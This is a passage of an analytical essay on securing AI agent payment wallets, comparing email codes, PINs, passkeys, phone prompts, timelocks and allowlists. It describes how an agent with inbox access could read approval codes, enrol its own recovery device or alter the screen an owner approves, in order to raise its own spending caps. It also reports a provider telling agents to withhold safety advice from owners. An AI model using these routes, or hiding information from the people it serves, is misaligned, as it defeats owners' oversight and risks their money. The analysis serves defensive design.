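An agent with email access breaks the first assumption. The second can fail even if the agent has never seen the inbox. An owner who expects a routine login might give the agent a code that approves a higher cap, or might agree to a cap of 100 and give it a code that approves 500. An email that listed the new caps would help if the owner read past the code. Circle's policy page describes the code as confirming "the policy change" but doesn't specify whether the email lists the new values.

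OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) draws the same distinction for companies. A valid credential may let an agent into a system, but it "does not inherently establish which specific actions are authorized". OpenAI tells security teams to check whom an agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

Fortune (2026) reports that payment systems have begun to record the action as well as the credential. The company that runs the agent turns the user's request into limits that other systems can enforce. In Fortune's example, an agent may search for a shirt for 15 minutes but may not buy one. The user sees and approves those limits before the agent starts, and the company signs a record that links the user's account, the agent and the task. A shop can then check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it.

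For the wallet, the equivalent would be a signed record that this owner approved raising this wallet's spending limit from 80 to 500 USDC a month. The owner would need to sign it on a device the agent cannot use. Otherwise the agent could produce a valid-looking record of an approval the owner never gave.

### Email under the US identity rules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rejects email for this kind of confirmation. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set rules for "out-of-band" authentication, in which a service confirms a person's identity through a separate channel from the one they are using to log in. The guidelines state that "Email SHALL NOT be used for out-of-band authentication".

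NIST gives three reasons against using email. Someone may need only a password to open the mailbox, and attackers can intercept mail as it passes through other servers or reroute it by tampering with the internet's address system. The list doesn't include AI agents, but the underlying objection applies to them too, because NIST wants proof that a person controls a particular device, and an email account can be open on any number of devices at once.

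The NIST guidelines allow both channels to end on one device, as long as it does not leak information from one to the other "without the claimant's participation". NIST probably wrote this with malicious software in mind, but the condition also covers an agent that copies a code from the owner's mail into the wallet's command line.

NIST wrote these rules for government services, and they do not bind Circle. They also exempt emailed codes that validate an address or help a person recover an account, because NIST does not count those uses as authentication. Circle could hardly apply that exemption to a change in a spending cap, but it is important when an owner loses a phone and has to recover the account.

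A related test in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* comes closer to consent. A login process demonstrates "authentication intent" if it requires the person to respond explicitly to each request. This is meant to make it harder for malicious software to use someone's credentials without their knowledge. A face scan alone may not show intent, because a phone's front camera can capture a face while its owner is doing something else, so NIST also requires a tap.

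NIST accepts typing a one-time code as a sign of intent. This was reasonable when people did nearly all the typing. An agent can now type a code as easily as its owner, so pressing a physical button or touching a fingerprint sensor is better evidence that a person took part.

NIST permits codes sent by text message or phone call but classes them as "restricted" because they are less secure than other methods. A service that uses them must warn its customers about the risks, offer at least one unrestricted alternative and plan for the method becoming unacceptable. NIST explains that customers may have a limited understanding of the risks and little ability to control them. Circle has warned its customers about email, which NIST rates below text messages, but has not given them an alternative.

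### The European rules on payments

NIST's rules mostly concern who is logging in. European payment law also deals with what the person is agreeing to.

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive requires "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments. A bank or other payment company must check at least two of three kinds of evidence: something only the customer knows, something only the customer has, and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. These must be independent, so that compromising one does not compromise another. Circle's two passcodes would fail this test because both go to the same inbox.

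For remote payments, the rules add a requirement called dynamic linking. The payment company must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the resulting code must become invalid if either changes.

Raising a spending cap involves no payee, so this requirement does not fit exactly, but Circle could easily adapt it. The owner would see the wallet, the old caps and the new ones, and the approval would work only for those values. An agent that obtained approval for 500 USDC a month could not use that approval to set a cap of 5,000.

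The European directive requires strong authentication for remote actions that carry a risk of payment fraud, and the detailed rules specifically require it when a customer creates or changes a list of trusted payees. Such a list is quite similar to an allowlist on an agent wallet. Whether the rules apply to Circle's wallets would depend on how regulators classify the service, but they are a sensible model for its design either way.

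Circle would need to tie each approval code to the new caps and show both on a separate device. If it only tied the emailed code to the caps, an agent with inbox access would receive a code valid for 500 USDC and submit it. If the separate device showed a code but no amount, the agent couldn't approve the change alone, but the owner might approve the wrong change.

### Five ways to approve a higher cap

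The main approval methods differ in whether the agent can reach them, whether the owner can see the change from 80 to 500 USDC, and how the owner recovers from losing access.

| Method | Can the agent reach it? | Does the owner see the new cap? | What if the owner loses it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed code | Yes, with access to the inbox | Only if the email states it | Recover the email account |
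| PIN | Yes, if the owner types it on a computer the agent controls | Only if the app adds a screen for it | Answer security questions, in Circle's version |
| Passkey | Not easily, if it requires a touch or fingerprint | Not on a screen the agent cannot alter, if used on the agent's computer | Use a synced copy or a second key |
| Phone prompt | Only if the agent can also operate the phone | Yes, if the app shows the caps | Enrol a new phone |
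| Hardware wallet with a screen | Only by breaking into the device | Yes, with a purpose-built app | Restore from a written phrase or enrol a replacement |

A PIN keeps the approval out of the inbox, and an agent is unlikely to guess it. Circle uses six-digit PINs in some of its other wallets and blocks entry for 30 minutes after three wrong attempts. An agent guessing around the clock could make 144 attempts a day, which gives it about a one in 7,000 chance of finding a random PIN. The greater risk is that the agent sees the owner type the PIN, which is worse than seeing an emailed code because the PIN can be reused.

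Passkeys do better because there is no code for the owner to read out or the agent to copy. A passkey is a cryptographic key stored on a device, which uses it to prove the owner's identity after a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN. But if the device has no screen, the owner has to trust the computer to show what the touch will approve. An agent in control of that computer could display a request for 100 USDC and send one for 500. Breckenridge and colleagues explain that a button press on such a device shows "that the human agreed, not to which message". They therefore conclude that a standard security key, a small device that holds a passkey, does not guarantee human approval when the agent controls the computer.

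A phone can solve both problems, though many apps do not. An authenticator app, which generates a new code every half minute or so, keeps codes out of the inbox but displays only digits. Apps that send an "approve" prompt to the phone can show more detail. But according to Breckenridge and colleagues, they usually tie the approval to a reference number chosen by the service, so the approval doesn't prove which request the owner saw.

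The agent must also be unable to operate the phone. Some phone agents work through accessibility features that let software read the screen and press buttons, so they could approve a prompt themselves. Requiring a fingerprint is safer, because the sensor sends its reading to secure hardware in the phone, and other software cannot imitate that reading.

Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype along these lines, called Countersign. The phone app displays the exact request, and the owner approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. The app then signs the request with a key that cannot leave the phone's secure hardware. The provider also receives evidence from Google or Apple that the app is genuine. This evidence is weaker on an iPhone, where the provider cannot check whether someone has removed the operating system's protections.

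Hardware wallets are small devices that hold a crypto key and show each request on their own screens. The researchers think several models from the French company Ledger can guarantee human approval, although someone would first have to write a suitable app for them. Hardware wallets are probably the safest of the five methods, but they can fail. PYMNTS's *AI Collapses Exploit Window in Crypto Wallet Hack* (August 2026) reported on a hack of Coldcard, a hardware wallet for Bitcoin, and attributed the failure to the software around the device's mathematics, which was itself sound.

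A device that costs more than the wallet holds is also hard to justify. For an owner with 500 USDC at stake, a phone prompt that shows all four caps and requires a fingerprint seems the best compromise. If the prompt showed only the monthly cap, the owner would miss the most dangerous part of the request, the increase in the per-transaction cap from 2 USDC to 500.

### What Circle already offers in other wallets

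Circle could build on approval features it already has. Circle's *Authentication methods* covers its user-controlled wallets, which developers build into their own apps. Users can log in with a Google, Apple or Facebook account, an emailed code, or a PIN. Those who choose a PIN authorize each action with it, or with a fingerprint or face scan on supported devices.

The same page includes a warning about the email option: "Email account compromise means wallet compromise." Circle therefore offers an alternative to developers who consider that risk too high, but not to owners of agent wallets, who are more likely than most people to give software access to their email.

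Circle built its agent wallets on these user-controlled wallets, so it may be able to reuse some of the work. It would need to change when it asks for the PIN. Requiring a PIN or fingerprint for each increase in the caps would leave the agent free to make ordinary purchases, whereas requiring a PIN for every payment would defeat the purpose of an agent wallet.

None of the existing methods is quite enough. An earlier version of Circle's page said it provided confirmation screens with transaction details for people who logged in by email or social account, but not for those with a PIN. Only the PIN method avoided relying on the inbox, so neither method offered both protections. Developers could also switch the confirmation screens off. Circle's modular wallets use passkeys, which would remove the emailed code, but the owner would still need a screen that the agent could not alter.

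Countersign gives some idea of how much work a better approval step would involve. Its core took about 800 lines of code on the provider's side and about 150 for each phone app, excluding the user interface and other standard parts. That is very little code for a company of Circle's size. A finished product would need far more work, including customer support, security reviews and a way to deal with lost phones, which the prototype lacks.

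### When the owner loses the phone

The hardest objection to separate-device approval is that users need a way to recover their accounts when they lose, break or trade in their phones. If Circle emailed a code to enrol a new phone, an agent with inbox access could claim that the old one was lost, enrol its own device and use it to approve its own payments.

Breckenridge and colleagues find this weakness in existing phone-prompt apps, which often fall back on text messages, copyable codes or backups. They accept that such fallbacks may suit ordinary logins, where it is important to get honest people back into their accounts. NIST's exemption for emailed recovery codes reflects a similar priority. So a provider could stop using email for approvals, as NIST's rule requires, and still leave the agent a way in through recovery.

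Circle's PIN recovery has a different weakness, because it relies on security questions that users choose at sign-up. An agent that reads a user's mail and documents may well have seen the answers, such as where the user went to school. NIST forbids services from prompting people to use security questions when they choose a password. But Circle's system also shows why companies are reluctant to remove fallbacks. Circle cannot recover a PIN itself, so a user who forgets both the PIN and the answers loses access permanently.

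An agent wallet can better tolerate slow recovery of a lost approval device, because the device would guard only changes to the policy. If the owner loses the phone, they can't raise the caps for a while, but the agent can still make payments under the old caps and the money stays where it is.

Circle could, for example, wait a week before enrolling a replacement phone and notify the old one at the start of the wait. If the agent had made the request, the owner would have seven days to refuse it, and the caps in the example would limit the agent's spending in that time to 40 USDC. Owners who wanted to regain access faster could enrol a second device in advance or keep printed recovery codes. Those codes would have to stay on paper, since the agent might be able to access a photograph of them in the owner's cloud storage.

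Passkeys that sync between devices make recovery easier, but a synced copy could end up on the agent's computer. NIST permits synced passkeys for many purposes, but not at its highest level of security, where the key must never leave the hardware that stores it.

### Friction and owners who are away

People buy agent wallets to avoid approving things, so any extra step is an inconvenience. This one would be fairly minor, because the owner would need the phone only to change the caps. Circle already interrupts the owner at that point to ask for a passcode, and confirming with a fingerprint may well be quicker than finding an email.

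Waiting for approval is a bigger problem when the owner is asleep or on a plane. A trading agent that reaches its cap at three in the morning may miss a good price. But an owner who wants the agent to have 500 USDC available overnight can approve that amount before going to bed. Stablecoin Insider tells owners to treat a cap that stops a payment as "a successful control, not an error for the agent to retry".

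Circle could make this easier by letting an approval expire. The owner might allow 500 USDC for one week of travel, after which the cap would automatically return to 80. This would also help with the forgotten permissions that Mauriello describes.

Separate-device approval would still accommodate owners who think that, because it is their money, they should be free to let an agent manage its own limits. They could approve a very high cap once, with the figure in front of them, and never think about it again. Under the present system, an owner can end up in the same position without making that decision, just by connecting an inbox.

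Google's experience with Android suggests that convenience may still take priority. Android once had a feature called Protected Confirmation, in which secure hardware displayed a request and signed exactly what it had displayed. This would have solved the problem of other software altering the screen. Breckenridge and colleagues report that the feature was discontinued because few developers adopted it and it was expensive to maintain. Demand might be greater now, since few apps at the time were exposed to an agent that could operate the rest of the phone, but a provider would have reason to doubt that.

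### Making increases harder than decreases

Separate-device approval makes it more important to treat raising a cap differently from lowering one. Circle currently treats the two the same way. An owner who is worried about an agent should be able to cut its cap from 80 USDC to 20 immediately from any logged-in device, even if they have lost their phone.

The risk in allowing this is small. An agent or an intruder could lower the caps to cause trouble, and a trading agent that could no longer pay might lose some money. But nobody could steal the balance that way, and the owner could restore the old caps with the phone.

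Circle would have to define carefully what counts as an increase. Removing a monthly cap of 80 USDC should need approval because it restores the default of 100. Adding an address to an existing allowlist also gives the agent more freedom, while adding one to a blocklist gives it less. The safest rule would be to compare everything the agent can do before and after the change, and to require the phone whenever the new policy permits something the old one did not. A single approval should cover the whole replacement, so that the owner does not have to remove one limit before setting another.

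For large increases, Circle could add a waiting period. Suppose the change from 80 to 500 USDC took effect 24 hours after approval. Until then, the old caps would apply, so the agent could spend at most 20 USDC before the owner had a chance to cancel. With a three-day wait, the agent could spend at most 40 USDC, its weekly cap.

A waiting period protects the owner only if they hear about the change. Email alone would be unreliable, because an agent that can manage the inbox may be able to delete the notice. The notice should also go to the approval device, with a button to cancel the change. Cancelling should be as easy as lowering a cap, since a mistaken cancellation only delays the change.

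Delays are a nuisance to honest owners. Someone who needs the agent to book a 300 USDC flight today does not want to wait until tomorrow for the money. Circle could reserve the wait for increases above some multiple of the old cap, or for cases in which the owner has recently enrolled a new phone. It could also reasonably let owners choose a longer or shorter wait, as long as shortening it counted as an increase in the agent's freedom and took effect only after the old delay.

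A waiting period would be useful even if Circle kept its emailed codes, as long as the notice reached the owner by a channel other than email. It is probably the best interim measure, since Circle could introduce it before an approval app was ready.

### People who approve without reading

Separate-device approval can establish that a person approved a request, but not that they thought about it. Breckenridge and colleagues' proof does not address this problem, because they explicitly leave aside whether people engage with the requests they approve or merely "rubber stamp" them.

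Some services used to show a number on both the computer and the phone and ask the person to approve if the two matched. NIST no longer accepts this method because people tended to approve without comparing the numbers. Attackers took advantage by sending repeated requests until the target approved one to make them stop. An agent could have the same effect without being malicious. If it treated each refusal as a temporary error and tried again, the owner might receive a dozen prompts in a short time.

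Part of the remedy is to limit how many prompts a service can send, as NIST recommends. Circle could allow an agent wallet only one request a day for a higher cap and let the owner use the notification to block further requests.

NIST also requires people to carry a code from one device to the other, so that they take an active part. Circle could adapt this by asking the owner to type the new cap into the phone. An owner who has to enter "500" is much more likely to notice that the figure is not 100. Typing the cap would take a few seconds, which seems acceptable for something an owner does perhaps once a month, though people would soon resent doing it for every payment.

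Even an attentive owner may approve a bad request. If the agent explains that three invoices are due and the cap is too low, the owner may agree without knowing that one invoice is fraudulent. The phone would accurately show the cap rising from 80 to 500 USDC, and the approval would be genuine, but the owner could still lose the full 500.

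## The case for limits that hold even if an approval fails

An approval can go wrong because of a stolen phone or a bug in the approval app, as well as a fraudulent invoice. It is sensible to assume that some approval will eventually fail, and to limit in advance how much the agent could spend when it does.

Ripple, a payments company, advises users of its transaction policies to start with low limits because it is "easier to raise limits than to recover from unauthorized transactions". It also recommends a cap on total value to back up the caps on single payments and on spending over time.

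Suppose an agent needs 60 USDC a month to buy data, and its owner has set aside 500 USDC for it. The most the owner can lose is what the agent can send before somebody stops it, minus what the owner can recover. With stablecoins, the owner usually recovers nothing.

### Why a settled payment is hard to recover

A cardholder can dispute a charge, and the bank may reverse it. Marino and Juels (2025) explain why a blockchain has no equivalent in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. Once the computers that maintain the ledger have agreed to add a transaction, nobody can erase or change it.

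Circle's *USDC Terms* state that "USDC transactions are not reversible" and that senders accept the risk of paying someone who refuses to return the money. Under its terms for agent wallets, Circle cannot cancel a transfer either. Paying through a larger company doesn't necessarily help. Stripe's *Stablecoin Payments* terms for sellers state that customers cannot reverse these payments once submitted and that Stripe does not support disputes over them. The customer must then rely on the recipient for a refund, which an honest seller may send but a thief won't.

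Circle can block an address, which stops USDC from moving into or out of it. Marino and Juels's claim that blockchain accounts can never be frozen is therefore too strong for USDC. But a block does not return the money to its owner, and it comes too late if the thief has already swapped the USDC for another token. In September 2025, Coinspeaker's *Stablecoin Giant Circle Exploring Reversible USDC Transactions* reported that Circle was studying ways to reverse transfers after hacks and fraud. Circle's agent wallet terms of May 2026 still describe confirmed transfers as irreversible.

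Crypto payments therefore have to rely on prevention for much of the protection that disputes and refunds give card users. In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, Algithami (2026) contrasts a blockchain payment with an ordinary request to a web service. An agent that gets a wrong answer about the weather can ask again with little harm done, but a mistaken payment may be a permanent loss.

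### A small balance

The simplest protection is to keep little money in the agent wallet. If it holds 60 USDC, the agent cannot send 500, whatever happens to the caps. The blockchain rejects any transfer larger than the balance, even if Circle's own check fails, for example because two requests arrive at the same moment. Only someone who can add money to the wallet can raise this limit.

The other 440 USDC has to be out of the agent's reach. A hardware wallet or a bank account with its own approval step would be safer than a second Circle wallet with the same login email, because an agent that can read the inbox could log in to that wallet too.

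*ERC-8199* (Kim, 2026), a draft standard for Ethereum wallets, builds in this separation. The agent gets its own wallet, which has no rights over the owner's, and the owner can withdraw the money or remove the agent at any time. Kim recommends that owners fund the agent's wallet with a transfer, because a token approval would give it a claim on the owner's wallet.

Prefunding also works only if the agent cannot refill the wallet itself. Circle's terms allow the owner "or your AI Agent" to opt in to outside services that sell USDC for ordinary currency, so an agent with access to saved card details could top up its own balance. Base, a blockchain from the crypto company Coinbase, offers automatic funding for some secondary accounts, with an option to skip approval prompts. This convenience exposes much more money than the secondary account holds.

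A refill can also be risky after something has gone wrong. Suppose the agent raised its caps and approved a contract to withdraw 500 USDC while the wallet held only 60. The contract could take the 60 and then collect later refills, even if the owner had since tightened the policy, because Circle does not cancel existing approvals when the policy changes that way. An owner who suspects this should send the next month's money to a new wallet.

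The main objection is that small balances interrupt work. An agent that spends 60 USDC in an average month may need 90 in a busy one. Its money may also be in the wrong place. *Fund a Circle Agent Wallet*, on skills.sh, describes two separate pools, one at the wallet's address on a particular blockchain and one in Gateway. An agent with 30 USDC in each cannot pay a 40 USDC bill until it moves some money.

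Smaller refills strengthen both effects. Four payments of 15 USDC a month would limit the most the agent could lose at once to 15 USDC, but would also give it four chances to run out. A pause in buying price data is usually harmless, but a trading agent that needs money to keep a position open could lose more during a pause than the 60 USDC the owner was trying to protect.

### A list of approved recipients

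A recipient allowlist limits where the money can go, and either the wallet provider or a blockchain contract can enforce it. It adds little protection if the agent can change the list the same way it can change the spending caps. At Circle, an agent with access to the inbox can do this.

Gnosis Pay, which links a payment card to a crypto wallet, is stricter. According to its help page, a contract restricts the company to one stablecoin, a daily limit and a single recipient, the official Gnosis Pay settlement address. Only the owner can change these rules. Someone who stole the company's spending key could not use it to send the money straight to their own wallet.

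Payments to a single approved address can still reach many sellers. Card purchases from different shops all settle through Gnosis Pay's address, so the contract does not limit which shops the cardholder can use. An owner who puts a marketplace or payment processor on an allowlist has the same problem.

An allowlist also cannot check whether a purchase was worthwhile. In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out that many systems treat a job as finished once the transfer succeeds, even if the seller delivers nothing. They also warn that an agent can misuse its authority through a series of individually valid payments. A monthly cap still applies when an agent splits one large payment into many small ones, but it doesn't stop the agent from buying the same 1 USDC report sixty times from an approved supplier.

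The stronger objection is that allowlists prevent open-ended purchasing. Finding a seller the owner has never heard of is one of the more useful things an agent can do. A list of three familiar suppliers would exclude most of the 42 services that Circle's marketplace had at launch.

*AESP* (2026) proposes a payment protocol for agents with eight checks, including a review of first payments. Payments that fail a check go to the owner's device for approval. Asking the owner would let the agent find new sellers, but it would be impractical for purchases of a tenth of a cent.

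Splitting the budget seems better for small purchases. The owner could put 50 USDC a month in a wallet that pays only regular suppliers and 10 USDC in one that can pay anybody. The agent could still try unfamiliar sellers, but they could take at most 10 USDC a month. This assumes that the agent cannot edit the first wallet's list of suppliers.

### Limits written into a contract

A smart account checks limits on the blockchain instead of on the servers of a provider such as Circle. A contract holds the money, and its code determines which requests can go through.

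The Ethereum specification ERC-4337 describes how this works. The agent signs a request, and a shared contract called the EntryPoint runs the account's validation code and carries out the request only if validation succeeds. The code can check spending rules as well as the signature, and it can set the earliest and latest times a request is valid. The specification also allows a separate channel for administrative changes, so an account can apply different rules to them than to payments.

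A session key is a limited key that the owner gives the agent while keeping the main key. ERC-7715, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, describes one way to request this kind of authority. An app asks the wallet to give a particular account an allowance, with an optional expiry date, and the wallet shows the request to the user. ERC-7715 makes the wallet responsible for enforcing the limits and warns that users must trust their wallet software to do this correctly. An owner therefore cannot tell from the term "session key" whether a contract enforces the limit.

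Spend permissions are more specific. Base defines each one by the owner's account, the spender, the token, the allowance, the length of each period, and the start and end dates. In the example, the owner would allow the agent's account to take up to 60 USDC every 30 days for three months. The contract keeps a running total of spending in each period. Only the owner's account can approve the permission, directly or through the owner's signature, and only the named spender can use it.

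Base's specification has no function for raising an existing allowance. To raise the limit, the owner has to approve a new permission, and the old one remains valid until it expires or someone revokes it. An owner who adds a permission for 100 USDC and forgets to revoke the one for 60 has allowed the agent to spend up to 160 USDC.

The allowance also resets at the end of each period, unlike Circle's rolling windows, so an agent could take 120 USDC within minutes by withdrawing just before and just after a reset. The money goes to the spender's own account first, so the permission does not control whom the agent pays from there.

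Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* distinguishes these contract limits from "policies", which Coinbase checks on its own protected servers. A fault on those servers would not loosen a contract limit. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends putting hard limits as close to the wallet as possible and letting other software handle questions such as whether a seller is suitable. It also warns that blockchain controls can be "rigid, expensive and too public" for institutions. For example, a company may not want competitors to see its list of suppliers.

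### When the contract is wrong

Contract code can have serious faults. Cantina's *Coinbase Spend Permissions Contract Audit* found two critical flaws in signature handling that could have let an attacker drain wallets. Participants in a public competition to find more faults reported dozens of issues, according to Cantina's *Coinbase Spend Permissions Competition Audit*, though the number partly reflects how hard they looked.

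The consequences could be worse than a failed spending cap. Coinbase says in its technical notes that it makes the contract managing these permissions an owner of the user's wallet, so that the contract can move the money. A serious fault in that contract could expose the full 500 USDC, even though the agent was allowed to spend only 60.

ChainSecurity's *Gelato Smart Wallet*, an audit of a different product, offers a similar lesson. ChainSecurity judged the wallet's security to be high overall, but its most important finding was a fault that let some checks be bypassed. It thought deeper testing would probably have revealed the fault.

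Contract limits are also harder to correct. Circle can repair a fault on its servers without asking owners to do anything. Developers often cannot change a deployed contract, so if one has a fault, owners have to move their money to a new one. Some contracts allow upgrades, but whoever controls the upgrades may be able to remove the limits.

### Making changes wait

Anyone with the owner's authority can raise a contract's spending limit. If the agent obtains that authority, the contract provides little protection unless changes to the limit take effect only after a delay.

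OpenZeppelin, which publishes standard contract code, describes a timelock. Someone schedules a change, and nobody can carry it out until a minimum delay has passed. During the delay, people with the right permission can cancel the change. Any change to the length of the delay has to go through the same process.

A pending change is also public. OpenZeppelin notes in the documentation for a related tool that monitoring systems can detect a scheduled action on the blockchain before it takes effect, so a warning does not have to depend on the owner's email.

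The delay has to cover the owner's withdrawals as well. Otherwise, an agent with the owner's authority could withdraw the full 500 USDC without raising the limit. Gnosis Pay's *About GP Safe* explains that the company transfers formal ownership of the account to an address nobody can use during set-up, and the real owner acts through a module that imposes a delay.

That delay is typically three minutes. According to Gnosis Pay's *Change GP Safe daily spending limit*, it also applies to new spending limits. Three minutes may be enough for an automatic alarm, but it doesn't help an owner who is asleep. In *Self-locked assets for individuals*, a discussion on the wallet project Safe's forum, one participant suggests delaying all transactions and settings changes for seven days, except for swaps through approved contracts.

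Kim recommends the opposite for the owner of an agent's separate wallet, who should always be able to withdraw immediately. That makes a rescue easier, but anyone who steals the owner's authority can empty the wallet just as quickly. For a wallet that holds 60 USDC, quick access is probably worth the risk.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes that two people sign before a company raises an agent's limits, while either of them can lower the limits alone. The second signature protects the company if one person approves a bad request.

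### Authority that expires or can be revoked

An expiry date limits the damage from a permission the owner has forgotten. An allowance of 60 USDC a month could cost the owner 720 USDC over a year, but only 180 if it expires after three months. A contract can enforce the date using the blockchain's clock, or a wallet provider can enforce it on its servers. Cobo, another wallet provider, gives an agent a key for an approved set of operations. The key stops working as soon as the task is complete, the permission expires or the owner revokes it.

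Expiry does not slow down an agent that spends its whole allowance in the first minute. It also fails if the agent can renew its own authority, which an agent with inbox access can do when a Circle session ends.

Revocation depends on someone noticing the problem in time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that submits a $50,000 trade. The system makes the trade wait for 64 blocks, the batches in which a blockchain records transactions. Five blocks later, the owner revokes the agent's authority. The network takes about 20 blocks to make the revocation final, so it takes effect at block 25 and the contract rejects the trade.

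If the owner had acted at block 50, the revocation would have become final at about block 70, six blocks too late. With no waiting period, the owner would have had almost no chance of stopping a payment the agent had already submitted. Revocation also cannot recover money that has left the owner's account, including any USDC the agent has drawn under a spend permission but not yet spent.

### One agent, three arrangements

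The owner of the agent that needs 60 USDC a month could protect the 500 USDC in several ways. The comparison below assumes the agent has spent nothing this month and the contract has no faults. A failed approval means the agent can use the owner's authority to change its limit. The figures include any money the agent spends usefully.

| Arrangement | Approval holds | Approval fails, but the owner stops the agent within a day | Approval fails and nobody notices |
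|---|---|---|---|
| 500 USDC balance, with a 60 USDC monthly cap that can change immediately | 60 a month | 500 | 500 |
| 60 USDC balance, refilled monthly by the owner | 60 a month | 60 | 60, plus each later refill |
| 500 USDC balance, with a 60 USDC monthly contract limit and a 48-hour delay on changes and owner withdrawals | 60 a month | 60, or 120 if a new period begins that day | 500 |

If a change to the cap takes effect immediately, a day's notice is useless because the agent can send all 500 USDC in one payment. The contract's delay helps a lot, but only if the owner is paying attention, and two days may be too short for someone who is travelling or ill.

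The small balance is the best choice for this agent. It needs no new software, and it limits the loss to 60 USDC even if the owner notices nothing until the next refill. The owner has to refill it twelve times a year. If each refill is worth 1 USDC of the owner's effort, prefunding costs 12 USDC a year and protects 440 USDC, so it is worthwhile if the yearly chance of losing that 440 is above about 2.7%. The chance may well be higher than that if the agent can read the inbox that receives its approval codes, but it may not be if the owner approves changes on a separate phone.

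A contract limit with a delay makes more sense when the agent needs a large balance, as some trading agents do. The owner can still keep any money the agent doesn't need in another wallet. If the owner has 500 USDC and the agent needs only 200, keeping the other 300 elsewhere reduces the largest possible loss from 500 to 200, even if the delay passes and nobody cancels the change.

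## How other agent payment products control changes to limits

Circle relies on the owner's email to control changes to limits. MetaMask, a widely used crypto wallet, also emails some owners when their agent needs a higher limit, and lets others approve the change in a phone app. The crypto exchange Coinbase gives agents no tool for raising their limits, so owners have to change them in their settings.

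Coinbase has several products for agents, with different rules. Coinbase for Agents connects an agent to the owner's ordinary exchange account, mainly for trading. The Agentic Wallet gives the agent its own wallet and is the closest equivalent to Circle's product. MetaMask's Agent Wallet also keeps the agent's money separate from the owner's main wallet. MetaMask's *Trading modes* and *Commands reference* describe the wallet's limits and how owners change them.

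| | Coinbase for Agents | Coinbase Agentic Wallet | MetaMask Agent Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation as of | 1 December 2026 | 11 August 2026 (login guide: 2 July) | 11 to 24 November 2026 |
| Where is the limit checked? | Coinbase's servers | Not specified | MetaMask's wallet service |
| Who can raise it? | The owner, in account settings | The owner, in the wallet interface | The agent can ask, but the owner has to approve |
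| How does the owner confirm? | Changes the setting; no further step described | Changes the setting; no further step described | Email link or phone app, depending on how the owner signed in |
| Does the confirmation show amount and payee? | Not described for a new limit | Not described for a new limit | Transaction details for payments, as of June; not described for a new limit |
| What about an agent that can read the owner's email? | No warning | The agent can read the login code itself | No warning in the quickstart |

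If an owner has set a daily limit of $20 and the agent tries to spend $500, Coinbase for Agents refuses the order, and the agent has no command for requesting a higher limit. MetaMask pauses the transaction and asks the owner. Circle refuses the payment but lets the agent request a higher limit, which takes effect once somebody enters a code sent by email.

### Coinbase's November controls

Coinbase announced new controls for Coinbase for Agents on 11 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). The next day, Bulusu described them in *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading* (2026) as trading limits and a choice of product permissions.

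Coinbase lets the owner set one limit for a single order and another for all orders over the preceding 24 hours. The company says neither the agent nor the user's prompts can change these limits. Coinbase checks every new or edited order on its servers and refuses any that would exceed either limit. A limit of zero stops the agent from placing any orders. The agent can look up its limits, and after a refusal Coinbase tells it how much is left.

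Coinbase's arrangement is better than Circle's because the agent cannot use its payment tools to request a change. An agent that can read the owner's email but cannot get into the Coinbase account has no obvious way to raise a limit. A bigger risk may be a browser where the owner is signed in to Coinbase, because an agent that can operate it may be able to open the settings page. Coinbase tells owners where to find that page but doesn't mention any extra confirmation for a higher limit.

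Coinbase does not cap orders unless the owner sets a limit, whereas Circle applies a default limit of 100 USDC a month.

Some actions don't count towards the limits, including closing a position and moving money between the owner's own portfolios. Exempting closures makes sense because a limit that kept an agent in a losing position could make the loss worse. Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it and leaves out fees, so a purchase at the market price can cost somewhat more than the limit.

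Coinbase for Agents protects against theft mostly by giving the agent no tool that can withdraw money from the account, so the agent can lose money through bad trades but cannot send it to a stranger's wallet. The only exception is x402 payments of up to 5 USDC each to data providers that Coinbase has chosen.

Coinbase describes no daily limit for these data purchases, though it says other account controls may apply. Without such controls, an agent could spend 500 USDC in a hundred payments. The money would go toward market data, so a thief would find it hard to collect. Owners can tell the agent to stay within a research budget, but Coinbase says such an instruction "is not a server-enforced session spending limit".

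Whether the owner gets to confirm an individual order depends on the chat program. Coinbase's official ChatGPT plugin, which is available to US customers, shows a confirmation card, but connecting ChatGPT through the custom option does not. When Coinbase tested orders through chat programs, Claude on the web showed a preview and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed the order in one turn. Claude's desktop app refused most of the orders that the web version placed.

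This is a good reason to check limits on a server, because an owner who switches chat programs could lose a confirmation they expect. The server's limits stay the same and apply even to orders the owner has confirmed on a card.

Coinbase also recommends creating a separate portfolio for the agent and funding it only with money the owner is willing to risk. The owner can then restrict the agent to that portfolio. But Coinbase tells agents in its set-up guide to explain this only if the user asks, and adds "Don't bring this up otherwise." An owner who sets up the connection by pasting a prompt into an agent may therefore never learn of this advice. Owners who use Circle can similarly miss the inbox warning.

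### Whether the research led to any changes

Coinbase announced its controls 15 days after Breckenridge and colleagues submitted their paper, which is weak evidence of a connection. Coinbase's documentation for the controls does not mention the research, and Coinbase had already promised when it launched the product in June that agents would operate "within limits you control". The November controls also apply to Coinbase for Agents, while the Agentic Wallet is the product most like Circle's.

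MetaMask already offered approval by email and phone in June, three months before the researchers contacted Circle, so neither method can be a response to the finding. MetaMask's current instructions for approvals and policy changes do not cite the research.

### Logging in to Coinbase's agentic wallet

In August, Coinbase told owners of the Agentic Wallet that only they could set its spending limits, which apply to each call to a paid service and to each session. It said agents "respect these limits but can't change them", which doesn't make clear where the limits are checked. The check could run on Coinbase's servers or in software on the agent's own computer, where it would be easier to get around.

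Other restrictions would reduce the damage if the limits failed. According to the same page, the agent can pay x402 services but cannot send USDC to an address of its choice or add money to the wallet.

The command-line version gives the agent more freedom. In July, Coinbase promoted it for sending payments, tipping creators and splitting bills, with caps per session and per transaction. Signing in requires a six-digit code that Coinbase emails to the user. Coinbase's *Authenticate Wallet*, the login guide for this version, noted on 2 July that an agent connected to the inbox "can read the OTP code directly". Otherwise, the agent has to get the code from the user.

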